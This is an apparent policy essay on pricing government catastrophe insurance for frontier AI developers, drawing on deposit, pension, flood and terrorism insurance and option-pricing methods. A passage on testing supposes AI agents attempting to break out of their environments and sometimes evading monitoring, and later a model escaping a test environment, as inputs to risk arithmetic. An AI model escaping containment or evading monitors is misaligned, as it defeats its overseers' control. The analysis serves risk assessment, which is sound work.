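Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers could use tests in place of the claims history they lack. Performance evaluations, which run a system under the conditions of normal use, would show how often it fails, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, would show how badly. Records of how much a customer uses the system would show the exposure.

This works well for an ordinary product. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop and wrongly pays 20 of 10,000 simulated requests. If it handles a million requests a year and the average mistake costs $50, the expected annual loss is 0.2% × 1 million × $50 = $100,000. If red teamers cannot trick it into paying more than $500 at a time, the insurer also knows roughly how much a single error can cost.

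Catastrophes are too rare for this method. When a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose a developer's models carry out a billion tasks a year, and the state wants evidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent. The failure rate per task would have to be below one in 100 billion, and showing this would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough for the result to apply there.

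Testers can measure some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, however. Suppose that a developer's agents try to break out of their environment ten times a year, that its monitoring misses 5 percent of attempts, and that 2 percent of the missed attempts would lead to a loss above $10 billion. The yearly chance is then

10 × 5% × 2% = 1%.

If the developer improved its monitoring so that it missed only 2.5 percent, the chance would halve and the premium would fall by $80 million. The developer could therefore see which improvements would lower its premium, and by how much. Outside testers could check the 5 percent by staging break-outs, but the 2 percent would remain a judgement. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a model that can evade monitoring is probably also better than average at doing damage afterwards.

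The scores can also be misleading. A premium proportional to METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. Trout and colleagues themselves consider standard benchmarks imprecise, good for sorting systems and spotting trends but less useful for pricing the risk of a particular system.

### Trout's expert survey

The fee in Trout's 2024 proposal requires almost no inspection. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey. Suppose the agency put the cost of one disaster at $30 billion and the experts put its yearly probability at 0.3 percent. That disaster would add 0.3% × ($30 billion − $10 billion) = $60 million to the price of the example layer.

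The usual way to keep forecasters honest is to pay them when they turn out to be right, but nobody can wait for a catastrophe to settle the accounts. Trout relies instead on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004, which scores the answers against one another. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns

ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ share that the experts predicted),

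where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Prelec's method also pays experts for predicting the others accurately. Suppose 100 experts choose among three ranges for the yearly chance of a disaster, and each point is worth $1,000:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 50% | 40% | −0.22 | −$220 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 35% | 35% | 0 | $0 |
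| Above 2% | 10% | 25% | 0.92 | $920 |

The most common answer loses money because it was less common than the experts expected, and the highest estimate does best because it was more common than they expected.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen a containment failure that never became public will rate the danger as high and suspect that other engineers have seen similar things. She expects "above 2 percent" to be a more common answer than people without her experience predict, so she expects her honest answer to pay best. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each expert's best choice if she expects a large enough majority of the others to be honest too. She never has to reveal the failure itself. Trout counts this as an advantage over inspection, because developers can share what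 their secrets imply about risk without exposing them.

The plan is weakest when there are few experts. If the price depended on the average of 100 estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of 1 percent would lower the average from 1 to 0.99 percent, which would cut the price of the layer by $1.6 million. With only ten experts, the same lie would cut the price by $16 million, and the payments for honesty would have to exceed that. A small group can also collude. If all ten agreed to answer "below 0.5 percent" while predicting that only a fifth of them would, each would score ln(1 ÷ 0.2) = 1.6, and the price would fall as well. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers modestly, and forbid respondents from running their own polls just before the survey.

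Experts can also sincerely agree on a wrong answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum compares answers only with other answers, not with actual outcomes, so it rewards a mistake that is more common than respondents predicted. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. A survey using this method the year before would presumably have found that insurers honestly considered the risk negligible.

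The survey also includes developers, who have a reason to understate the risk because the results set their fees. Trout offers two remedies. The government could pay much more for honest answers, or it could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee. Under the second remedy, developers would still gain by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. This would discourage collusion, but it would also give developers a reason to exaggerate the risk. Trout therefore wants independent experts to make up the great majority of respondents. But these experts lack the developers' knowledge of what happens inside the laboratories, which was the reason for surveying developers.

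The survey questions need more work than the payments do. Trout's example question is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster, and he recommends that the fee depend on computing power. Two developers that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, even if they ran their laboratories very differently. Trout criticised the old nuclear fee for the same fault. To avoid it, the survey would have to ask about each developer by name, and few outsiders could answer well without reading inspectors' and testers' reports. So the survey looks more useful as a way of combining such evidence than as a replacement for it.

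Trout says that studies of the method so far agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing. He was more guarded about such mechanisms in general in his 2025 article, writing that "considerable work remains" before tools such as prediction markets could help a government set premiums.

### The record of cyber insurance

Based on experience with cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers could accurately price an individual AI company's risk. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked factors, such as the size of the business and the sector its products serve. For a few frontier developers of roughly similar size in the same industry, that would be close to a flat premium.

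Trout replies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that cyber insurers have priced their market as a whole fairly well. He measures this by the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, which insurers usually want to be between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for the year was 32.4 percent, lower than before. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which sceptics treat as a failure of pricing. Trout blames the pandemic, when employees worked from home on poorly protected computers, and points out that the ratio later fell back.

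He concedes that this is weak evidence of whether insurers charged each customer the right price, which was Schwarcz and Wolff's point. An insurer that charged every customer the same price could have an excellent loss ratio and give none of them a reason to improve.

Trout and colleagues come closer to answering the objection by comparing insurers. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as a sign that insurers can reduce claims by choosing customers carefully, requiring security measures and giving advice. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses grew by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy.

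Neither comparison is conclusive. In any ranking by results, the gap between top and bottom reflects luck as well as skill, and firms that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with. The evidence does suggest that insurers can tell some good risks from bad ones, and cyber insurers now give discounts of up to 25 percent for strong security. But they learned to do this from thousands of customers and frequent claims.

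Trout's other reply is that crude prices still help. Premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations give it a reason to release less, or more slowly, though they may not make it more careful. He thinks competition pushes developers to do too much as well as to take too little care. Insurers can also refuse cover to anyone who lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, without having to estimate probabilities.

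From his case studies, he distinguishes risks that insurers have recognised but cannot measure well from risks they have never thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers, who had not foreseen long lockdowns, took heavy losses. On this reading, insurers could probably set a workable price for an AI-assisted attack on cloud providers, which people have already imagined in detail, but not for a kind of accident that nobody has thought of.

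In all of these successes, insurers priced only the lower layers of the risk. Trout notes that cyber insurers protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, and that nuclear insurers' losses stop at the policy limit. The state would cover the layer that these insurers declined to sell, so their record is only weak evidence that anyone can price it.

### Risk tiers and higher retentions

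If nobody can tell whether a developer's risk is 0.8 or 1.2 percent a year, the state could sort developers into a few tiers and charge one price in each. An examiner would only have to decide which developers are clearly safer than others. With assumed yearly chances of 0.3, 1 and 3 percent, covering the layer of losses from $10 billion to $50 billion would cost $48 million, $161 million and $483 million, respectively.

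However, a developer in the middle of the worst tier gains nothing from a modest improvement, while one near the boundary can save $322 million a year by crossing it and would dispute every point of its assessment. Narrower classes would reduce both problems. Ten classes could span the range from 0.1 to 5 percent if the premium rose about 54 percent from each class to the next. The 5-percentage-point steps between flood insurance's ten classes would be far too small for developers whose risks might differ by a factor of 50.

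The state could assign the classes with a points schedule like the one American property insurers use for fire. That schedule scores each community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its water supply, fire department and emergency communications, and insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents. A version for frontier developers could count the results of staged break-outs, the share of incidents that monitoring caught, and how much access the developer gave its examiners. Fire insurers can use claims to check whether their points predict losses. The state could not do this for AI catastrophes, so it would have to revise the weights as it learned which weaknesses had led to smaller incidents.

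The state needs even less information to raise a riskier developer's retention. If the public layer started at $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the state's expected cost in the example would fall from $161 million to $92 million, a 43 percent drop. The percentage would be the same whether the true chance was 0.1 or 5 percent, as long as the curve kept the same shape.

The extra retention also has a higher expected cost for a more dangerous developer, without anyone having to measure the danger. Bearing the band from $10 billion to $20 billion has an expected cost of $7 million a year for a developer with a 0.1 percent chance of a loss above $10 billion, and $347 million for one with a 5 percent chance. A premium can reflect only what examiners find, but the retention also reflects weaknesses that the developer has hidden from them. But the retention works through the developer's own opinion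 of its risk. A chief executive who sincerely believes the chance is 0.1 percent will expect the band to cost $7 million a year even if the true chance is 5 percent, and only a premium set by someone else would correct him.

A retention also works only if the developer can pay it after a disaster. The state could require the developer to keep the additional $10 billion in safe assets. If that money could otherwise have earned 3 percentage points more, the requirement would cost the developer $300 million a year, nearly twice the original premium, whether or not a disaster occurred. Because the requirement is so expensive, the state should impose it only for faults that a developer can correct within months, such as a failed containment test, and lift it as soon as a second test shows they are fixed.

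## Estimating the cost of a guarantee with fair-value and option-pricing methods

The expected loss of a layer is only part of its cost, because investors also charge for bearing risk. A government that gives the cover away can overlook the cost entirely. The American terrorism programme has paid no claims since Congress created it in 2002, but it has given insurers catastrophe cover every year, and a private reinsurer would have charged for that. Economists estimate such a charge by looking at what investors demand for bearing similar risks, or by treating the guarantee as a financial option and pricing it with a formula.

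### What a government budget leaves out

Suppose the state makes two promises, each with a 1 percent chance a year of costing $10 billion. One pays out after an earthquake, and the other only in a deep recession. The expected payout is $100 million a year for both, but an investor would charge more to take over the second, because she would lose money on it when her other investments had already fallen. Taxpayers are in much the same position. Unlike an expected-payout estimate, a fair-value estimate includes this extra charge for market risk, the part of a risk that moves with the whole economy.

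The choice of discount rate can turn an apparent profit into a cost. Suppose the government lends $100 for a year and expects to get back $104 on average, after defaults. Under American budget rules, the government discounts that repayment at the interest rate on Treasury debt. At 3 percent, the repayment is worth $104 ÷ 1.03 = $100.97 today, so the loan seems to earn the government about $1. If private lenders would want 6 percent for the same risk, the repayment is worth only $98.11, and the loan costs the government about $1.90.

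The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, does both calculations for federal loans and loan guarantees. CBO's latest report, *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, covers 94 programmes and $1.9 trillion of credit. It estimates that the new loans and guarantees would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under budget rules but cost $51.9 billion at fair value. The previous edition, CBO (2026), estimated a saving of $12.5 billion and a cost of $52.6 billion. Every programme had a higher estimated cost at fair value. Of the 76 programmes that Congress funds each year, 45 were estimated to cost nothing or make money under budget rules, but 26 of those had a cost at fair value.

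For some kinds of loans, CBO multiplies expected losses by a loss multiple, which is the premium investors demand for the risk divided by the loan's loss rate. If investors demand a premium of 3 percentage points on loans that lose 1 percent a year, the multiple is 3, so CBO counts each dollar of expected loss as three dollars.

Economists disagree about whether budgets should include this charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* notes that supporters of fair value want the cost of credit programmes to reflect market risk, and that the change could make borrowing more expensive. The main objection is that the Treasury borrows at its own low rate and does not pay the risk premium, so the budget would record a cost that is never paid in cash. That objection is reasonable when estimating how much money the Treasury will need, but fair value is the better guide for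 setting a developer's premium because it approximates what the developer would have had to pay someone else.

Federal insurance gets less scrutiny than federal loans. The budget records insurance programmes on a cash basis, as premiums and other income minus claims (CBO 2022). CBO's projections include the average payout across many possible disasters, but they generally cover only ten years and don't adjust for market risk. CBO has published supplementary estimates for pension insurance that do adjust for market risk. A public backstop for AI would probably fall under the same rules unless Congress wrote different ones.

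### How free terrorism cover came to look profitable

CBO put the ten-year cost of a two-year extension of the terrorism programme at $1.5 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Feds See TRIA 10-Year Cost as $1.5 Billion* (2006). By 2014 it projected a net saving from a Senate bill to renew the programme, with $3.5 billion of extra spending and $4.0 billion of extra revenue over ten years. After Congress renewed the programme in January 2015, *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* (Torregrosa, Beider and Willie, 2015) projected $3.1 billion of spending and about $3.5 billion of revenue.

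Insurers pay nothing in advance for this cover, so the revenue comes from a surcharge on commercial policyholders after an attack. The Treasury must collect 140 percent of part of what it pays. That part is the total insured loss or a fixed threshold, whichever is lower, minus what insurers have paid. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* describes the programme's earlier terms, under which the threshold was $27.5 billion. By 2022 it had risen to $42.7 billion. CBO worked through two hypothetical attacks in 2022, each causing $50.4 billion of insured losses. The last two rows below show the result of applying the 140 percent rate to its figures.

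| | Losses fall on a few insurers | Losses fall on many insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $19.2 billion | $37.1 billion |
| Treasury pays | $31.2 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Gap up to the $42.7 billion threshold | $23.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Surcharge at 140 percent | $32.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Treasury's net result | Gains $1.7 billion | Loses $5.5 billion |

The Treasury would make money on the first attack, even though it paid more than twice as much at the start. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) concluded that the programme saves the government money on average for this reason. It added that the government still bears the catastrophic losses, and that the saving could disappear if lawmakers changed the surcharge after an attack. CBO thinks lawmakers might well hesitate to collect it, especially in a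 weak economy. A fair-value estimate would count this possibility as a cost, because the Treasury would be least able to collect when it most needed the money.

The probabilities behind these estimates are also uncertain. CBO told Congress in 2014 that nobody could reliably predict how much damage terrorists might do in a given year, and that its estimate was an average weighted by industry experts' opinions. An estimate for AI would also rest on opinions, with fewer risk models and no comparable history of attacks to inform them.

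Congress has shown little interest in charging for the cover. In January 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment that would have cut the government's share of losses and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers. The committee's report, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), notes that the committee had asked CBO for a cost estimate but had not received one when it filed the report in March. On 29 June the House passed the bill, which would extend the programme to the end of 2034, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026).

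If an AI backstop copied the surcharge, CBO might well report that it saved money, even though developers paid nothing in advance.

### Merton's formula

Fair-value estimates work best when investors already trade something similar to the guarantee. When they don't, CBO warns that it may underestimate the risk premium. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) gives a method that doesn't require a similar guarantee, only the value of the firm's assets and a measure of how much that value varies.

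Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 90 in a year's time, and the state guarantees the deposits. If the assets are worth 95 at the end of the year, the bank pays its depositors and the guarantee costs nothing. If they are worth 70, the state must add 20. A put option, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price, produces the same payments. Someone with the right to sell the bank's assets for 90 would ignore it if they were worth 95, and would gain 20 by using it if they were worth 70. The guarantee is therefore worth as much as the put option, and the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 gives its price:

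*G* = *B* e^(−*rT*) N(−*d*₁ + *σ*√*T*) − *V* N(−*d*₁)

*d*₁ = [ln(*V* ÷ *B*) + (*r* + *σ*² ÷ 2) *T*] ÷ (*σ*√*T*)

- *G* is the value of the guarantee today.
- *V* is the value of the firm's assets today.
- *B* is the guaranteed debt, including interest, that falls due at the end.
- *T* is the time until then, in years.
- *r* is the risk-free interest rate.
- *σ* is the volatility of the assets, meaning roughly how much their value varies in a year.
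- N(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, the usual bell curve, falls below *x*.

With assets of 100, debts of 90, one year, zero interest and a volatility of 10 percent, *d*₁ is 1.10. The formula then gives 90 × 0.158 − 100 × 0.135, or about 0.7 after rounding at the end. The value rises much faster than the volatility:

| Volatility of the assets | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|
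| 10% a year | 0.7 |
| 20% a year | 3.6 |
| 40% a year | 10.6 |

The formula does not include the assets' expected growth rate. In theory, a trader could reproduce the guarantee's payments by continually buying and selling the assets, and the cost of doing so doesn't depend on anyone's growth forecast. The formula gives a fair value rather than an expected payout. If the assets had a volatility of 20 percent and expected growth of 5 percent, the state would pay out about 2.5 on average, compared with the formula's 3.6. The difference of 1.1 is the charge for market risk.

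### What this implies for a flat premium

Suppose the state guarantees one bank with a volatility of 10 percent and another with 20 percent, and charges each the average value of the two guarantees, 2.15. The safer bank pays three times what its guarantee is worth, and the riskier one pays 60 percent of what its guarantee is worth. The United States charged banks a flat rate for deposit insurance for decades.

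The safer bank also has a reason to become riskier. If it moves into assets with 20 percent volatility after paying for its guarantee, the guarantee becomes worth 2.9 more. Its owners gain that amount even if the new assets are worth no more than the old ones, because the owners keep any value above 90 and the state covers any shortfall below it. A developer with a flat-priced backstop would have a similar incentive to take more risk with its models, to the extent that the state covered losses the developer would otherwise have paid.

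Requiring owners to put in more of their own money reduces the cost of the guarantee. If the riskier bank's owners added 10, so that its assets were worth 110, the cost would fall from 3.6 to 1.6. The same reasoning supports a higher retention in reinsurance, and the formula estimates how much the extra capital would save the guarantor.

The owners of a judgment-proof developer have something like a put option even without a guarantee, because they can hand over the company and leave the victims with the rest of the loss.

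### A layer as two call options

A reinsurance layer is also an option, but on the size of a disaster's losses, not on a firm's assets. A call option pays the amount by which something exceeds a fixed level. A layer that begins at a trigger *T* and ends at a cap *C* pays, for a total loss *L*,

max(0, *L* − *T*) − max(0, *L* − *C*).

The state sells the first call option and keeps the second, which removes its liability above the cap. For a layer from $10 billion to $50 billion, the amounts are:

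| Total loss | First call option | Second call option | Layer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| $80 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |

*Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance Contracts against Catastrophic Loss* (Cummins, Lewis and Phillips, 1999) used this structure to price a proposed federal scheme for hurricanes, earthquakes and volcanic activity. The government would sell insurers up to 1,000 contracts a year. If a disaster caused the whole industry more than $25 billion in losses, each contract would pay $1 million for every $1 billion of losses between $25 billion and $50 billion. Private reinsurers offered almost no cover at that level.

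Because the contracts pay out according to industry losses, an insurer gains nothing from being careless. Suppose an insurer with 1.2 percent of the market buys 12 contracts that each pay $15 million after a $40 billion disaster. It receives $180 million, so if its own losses are $480 million, it bears $300 million. If it had insured more vulnerable buildings and lost $504 million, it would still receive $180 million and would bear the extra $24 million. Such contracts would not work for a scheme that covered five AI developers directly, because one developer's accident could account for all of the industry's losses. They would work better if the state reinsured the many insurers whose customers use AI.

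Cummins and colleagues argued that the government has an advantage over private reinsurers because it can spread losses over time. A private reinsurer may charge the right price for a disaster expected once in a century and still go bankrupt if it happens in the second year. The government can borrow cheaply to pay the claims and repay the debt from later premiums. Cummins and colleagues still suggested adding a charge for risk, partly so that private reinsurers could compete with the government and eventually replace it.

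Cummins and colleagues priced the contracts at the expected loss plus expenses, on the assumption that hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. They treated the result as a reservation price, the lowest the government should accept. If an auction produced a higher price, the government would take it, and if no bid reached the reservation price, it would not sell. They did not use a full option-pricing model because the usual formulas assume that traders can hedge by adjusting their holdings as prices move, whereas a catastrophe makes losses jump before anyone can react. Option prices are also very sensitive to estimates of volatility, and the data were poor, since reliable figures for the value of insured property came only from the ten-yearly census.

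### Why the formulas fit AI badly

A new risk can still be priced this way. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies Merton's approach to stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, although nobody had previously estimated the cost of insuring them. Stablecoin issuers hold reserves, many of which have market prices, but no traded asset rises and falls with the harm that AI systems do to third parties. A trader therefore could not hedge an AI backstop even if the losses grew gradually. The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose would begin to create such an asset.

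Share prices do not solve this problem, though analysts have used them for banks. *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK*, a 1995 Bank of England paper, estimated the value of the guarantee from the share prices and deposits of eight large banks. The method works because the owners' stake is also an option on the assets. In the earlier example with 10 percent volatility, the stake is worth 10.7 (assets of 100, minus debts of 90, plus the guarantee) and has a volatility of about 81 percent a year. An analyst who observed both figures could calculate the value and volatility of the assets, and from these the price of the guarantee.

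But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a catastrophe, which would cause $1 trillion of harm for one and $5 trillion for the other. Shareholders in both expect to lose $10 billion a year, so the risk lowers both share prices equally. The second developer's share price does not reflect the additional $40 billion a year of expected harm that it could not pay for.

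Most changes in a developer's share price also reflect revenue, competition and the cost of computing rather than safety, so a premium based on volatility would mainly charge developers for uncertain sales. Investors might even push the share price up if a company cut testing to release a model sooner.

Share prices from a period without disasters are little help in estimating the risk of rare ones. Suppose the bank with 10 percent volatility also had a 1 percent chance each year of losing half its assets overnight. The guarantee would be worth about 1.0 instead of 0.7, yet in 99 years out of 100 an analyst would see no sign of the extra risk. For AI, rare disasters account for nearly all of the state's cost, so the formula would miss most of it.

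How officials will behave is also uncertain. The Bank of England paper notes that the guarantee was harder to value because the Bank's decisions to rescue a failing bank depended heavily on the condition of the other banks. After an AI accident, a government that feared losing a national industry might likewise give a developer more support than its cover promised.

Market risk would probably be a much larger part of the cost than it is for hurricanes. A $15 billion loss from a faulty model might barely affect the stock market, but a disaster large enough to reach the top of the state's layer could easily cause a crash, especially as investors have put so much money into AI. The charge for risk should therefore rise with the size of the loss. The table takes the expected costs of the $10 billion to $50 billion layer from the earlier example, where the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion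 was 1 percent, and applies an assumed loss multiple to each part:

| Part of the layer | Expected yearly cost | Assumed loss multiple | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $20 billion | $69 million | 1.2 | $83 million |
| $20 billion to $30 billion | $41 million | 1.5 | $61 million |
| $30 billion to $40 billion | $29 million | 2 | $58 million |
| $40 billion to $50 billion | $22 million | 2.5 | $56 million |

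The whole layer now costs about $260 million a year instead of $161 million. The top part costs two-thirds as much as the bottom part, compared with one-third when priced by expected loss. The multiples are guesses, and nobody has market data to estimate them from.

### What the methods can still do

The earlier estimates of the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion ran from 0.1 to 5 percent, which put the expected cost of the layer between $16 million and $805 million. With a loss multiple between 1 and 2.5, its fair value lies between $16 million and about $2 billion a year. That range is far too wide to yield a price, but officials can use it to rule some prices out. A premium of zero or $5 million would be a subsidy on any of these assumptions, and lawmakers who wanted one would have to defend it as a subsidy.

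The calculation can also start from a proposed premium and find the loss probability it implies. If Congress proposed a premium of $100 million a year for the layer, it would cover the expected loss only if the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion was at most about 0.6 percent. With a loss multiple of 2, the limit would be about 0.3 percent. Experts who could not agree on a probability might still agree that 0.3 percent was too low for a particular developer. This seems to be the most practical use of the method, because it turns a political decision about price into a claim that inspectors and outside researchers can dispute.

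The state could get a market price by selling a small part of its risk, as the federal flood insurance programme does. According to CBO, in 2022 the programme paid $61 million in first-year premiums for catastrophe bonds that would cover part of its losses from a storm costing it between $6 billion and $10 billion. The shares that CBO lists add up to $450 million of cover, so the programme paid about 13.6 cents per dollar of cover. If the state sold 5 percent of its AI layer, or $2 billion of cover, and investors charged 8 cents per dollar, the same rate for the whole layer would come to $3.2 billion a year. If the developer paid only $161 million, the state could estimate the subsidy at up to about $3 billion.

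That figure would overstate the cost to taxpayers. CBO notes that investors may charge a "novelty premium" for new kinds of risk, and private investors must set money aside in advance, while the state can borrow after a disaster. But officials could still learn from changes in the price. If it doubled after a model escaped from a test environment, they would have a reason to re-examine the developer before the next renewal. The state would have to sell a separate slice for each developer, since the price of a slice of the whole pool would not show which member had become more dangerous.

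Congress could also require a fair-value estimate, as it did for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue. A law creating an AI backstop could require CBO to publish a range of estimates for each developer every year, alongside the developer's premium. Cutting a premium would then raise the reported subsidy in the same year, whereas under cash accounting the budget would show only a small loss of income.

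## Why public insurance programmes move toward flat prices

A published estimate of each developer's fair premium would not require Congress to charge it. Governments have often charged the people or firms they insured nearly the same premiums despite knowing that some were riskier than others. Their reasons vary, and only some would apply to AI.

### Laws that fix or forbid a price

When Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, it required the agency to charge every bank the same rate regardless of risk, about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) traces the end of this system to the bank failures of the 1980s, which drained the insurance fund. In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to base each bank's premium on its risk. Two years later the agency sorted banks into nine classes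 by their capital and examiners' confidential ratings. The safest class paid 23 cents per $100 and the riskiest paid 31 cents.

Congress soon undid most of the FDIC's risk-based pricing. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalised, highly rated banks while its insurance fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For about ten years, more than 95 percent of banks paid nothing. By 2005, over 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in insured deposits and had never paid a premium.

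The zero price for deposit insurance reflected the size of the fund rather than the risk to it. Shaffer argued in *Deposit Insurance Pricing* that the high rates of the early 1990s were an overreaction to past losses, and that cutting them almost to zero was also an overreaction. An AI pool would face the same temptation to cut premiums after a few years without an accident, when its fund looked full, even though the developers' models were far more capable than when the pool began.

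Congress also sets premiums for the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which pays workers' pensions, up to a limit, when a bankrupt employer has not set aside enough money. According to PBGC's *Premium rates*, an employer with its own pension plan paid $31 a year per participant in 2007 and pays $111 in 2026. If the plan is underfunded, the employer also pays $52 for every $1,000 of the shortfall, up from $9 in 2007.

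This extra charge depends on risk, but only partly. Suppose two employers each have 10,000 people in their plans and a shortfall of $50 million. Each pays

10,000 × $111 + 50,000 × $52 = $3.71 million,

even if one is thriving and the other is close to bankruptcy, and PBGC is likely to lose money only on the second. GAO's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2012) concluded that underfunding alone was a poor guide to future claims. The extra charge also stops at $751 per person, which an employer reaches with a shortfall of about $14,400 per person, so the very worst-funded plans pay no more than moderately bad ones.

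Congress froze the $52 rate in a 2022 law, according to Chief Investment Officer's *PBGC Unveils 2026 Premiums With Modest Adjustments* (2025). The flat charge still rises every year, so if a plan's shortfall stays the same, the flat charge makes up a slightly larger share of its premium each year.

### Keeping cover affordable

Flood Re, a British scheme launched in 2016, helps households at high risk of flooding buy home insurance. An insurer can pass a home's flood risk to Flood Re at a fixed price that depends on the home's council tax band, a rough measure of its value. From April 2027, cover for a building and its contents in England will cost the insurer £177 in the lowest band and £1,667 in the highest, according to Flood Re's *Popular FAQs*.

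Suppose a flood would do £40,000 of damage to either of two homes in council tax band D, in the middle of the range. One has a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year and the other 1 in 200, so their expected annual losses are £2,000 and £200. Flood Re will charge £313 for each.

Flood Re expects to lose money on its policies every year (Flood Re, 2026), and a levy on all home insurers makes up the difference. The levy rose from £135 million to £160 million (Flood Re, 2025). The new levy comes to about £460 for each of the 346,200 policies that insurers passed to the scheme in 2024–25.

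Much of this money has gone to people who need it least. The floods minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the top two tax bands contain 4 percent of homes but account for 20 percent of claims (Hansard, *Flood Insurance*, 2026). One claim, for more than £3 million, covered an indoor swimming pool and a quad garage. The government now wants to limit claims from 2028 and change the premiums. Premiums already depend on a property's value and not its risk, although an opposition MP objected that the changes would cause this.

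Flood Re has one rule that limits the harm from its low prices. It excludes homes built after 2009, so developers who build on a flood plain cannot rely on it.

American terrorism reinsurance goes further, because insurers pay nothing for it in advance. Congress wanted insurers to start selling terrorism cover again after 2001, and charging them nothing was the quickest way to persuade them. An insurer of Manhattan skyscrapers pays the same as an insurer of Kansas grain stores. The programme limits moral hazard only by making insurers keep some of the loss. Each bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the covered kinds of insurance, then 20 percent of its losses above that. If better barriers would cut the loss from a bomb by $10 million, an insurer already past its deductible would save only $2 million, and would have little reason to offer the owner a bigger discount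 than that.

The incentive to take care is plainly weak, but it is hard to tell whether insurers or owners have become less careful or spent less on security. The programme has never paid a claim, so nobody can measure the effect by comparing the losses of careful and careless owners.

### Solidarity as a deliberate aim

France charges a single rate for natural disaster cover because it wants everyone to share the cost. Ordinary property policies have had to include this cover since 1982, and policyholders pay for it through a surcharge on their premium. The state-owned reinsurer, the Caisse centrale de réassurance, covers half the losses of insurers that use it, plus all losses above a threshold. *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, links the scheme to the preamble of the 1946 constitution, which proclaims that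 all French people are equal in bearing the burden of national calamities. HCSP (2025), the French government's planning body, counts it among the most solidarity-based schemes.

On 1 January 2025 the government raised the surcharge from 12 to 20 percent for homes and businesses, and from 6 to 9 percent of the fire and theft premium for cars. The average household's yearly cost was expected to rise from €25 to about €40. The rates had not changed since January 2001, according to France's National Assembly. By then, drought damage to buildings had averaged €1.35 billion a year over the latest five years, nearly twice its long-run average of €700 million, and the reinsurer had used up its reserves.

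Solidarity has brought benefits. About 97 percent of homes in mainland France have the cover, and the reinsurer estimates that the cover would cost ten times as much in the French Antilles without the scheme. Charging the full cost could also seem unfair to a household that has lived for decades in a place that now floods more often, because the household did not choose the extra risk.

But the flat price gives nobody a reason to build elsewhere, and the auditors warn that people who are certain of cover may take fewer precautions. France relies on local plans that restrict building in dangerous areas, but in 2023 these covered only 74 percent of the people living in flood-prone areas of mainland France, and more than half of the flood plans were over ten years old. An AI backstop that charged a flat price would likewise depend entirely on its safety rules to limit risk, and those rules would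 go out of date much faster than a flood map.

### Payers who resist and payers who cannot pay

Banks resisted even the old flat rate. By 1950 the deposit insurance fund had passed $1 billion, and after banks complained, the FDIC began returning part of their premiums. The rebates ended only when bank failures mounted in the 1980s. Until heavy losses occur, fund managers cannot easily show that a large balance is too small.

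GAO examined an option under which PBGC would also base premiums on an employer's financial health, so that the riskiest employers would pay up to $257 a year more per person. Some employers and pension experts objected that companies would close their pension plans, that premiums would rise in recessions, when companies could least afford them, and that it was unfair to make today's employers pay for earlier bankruptcies.

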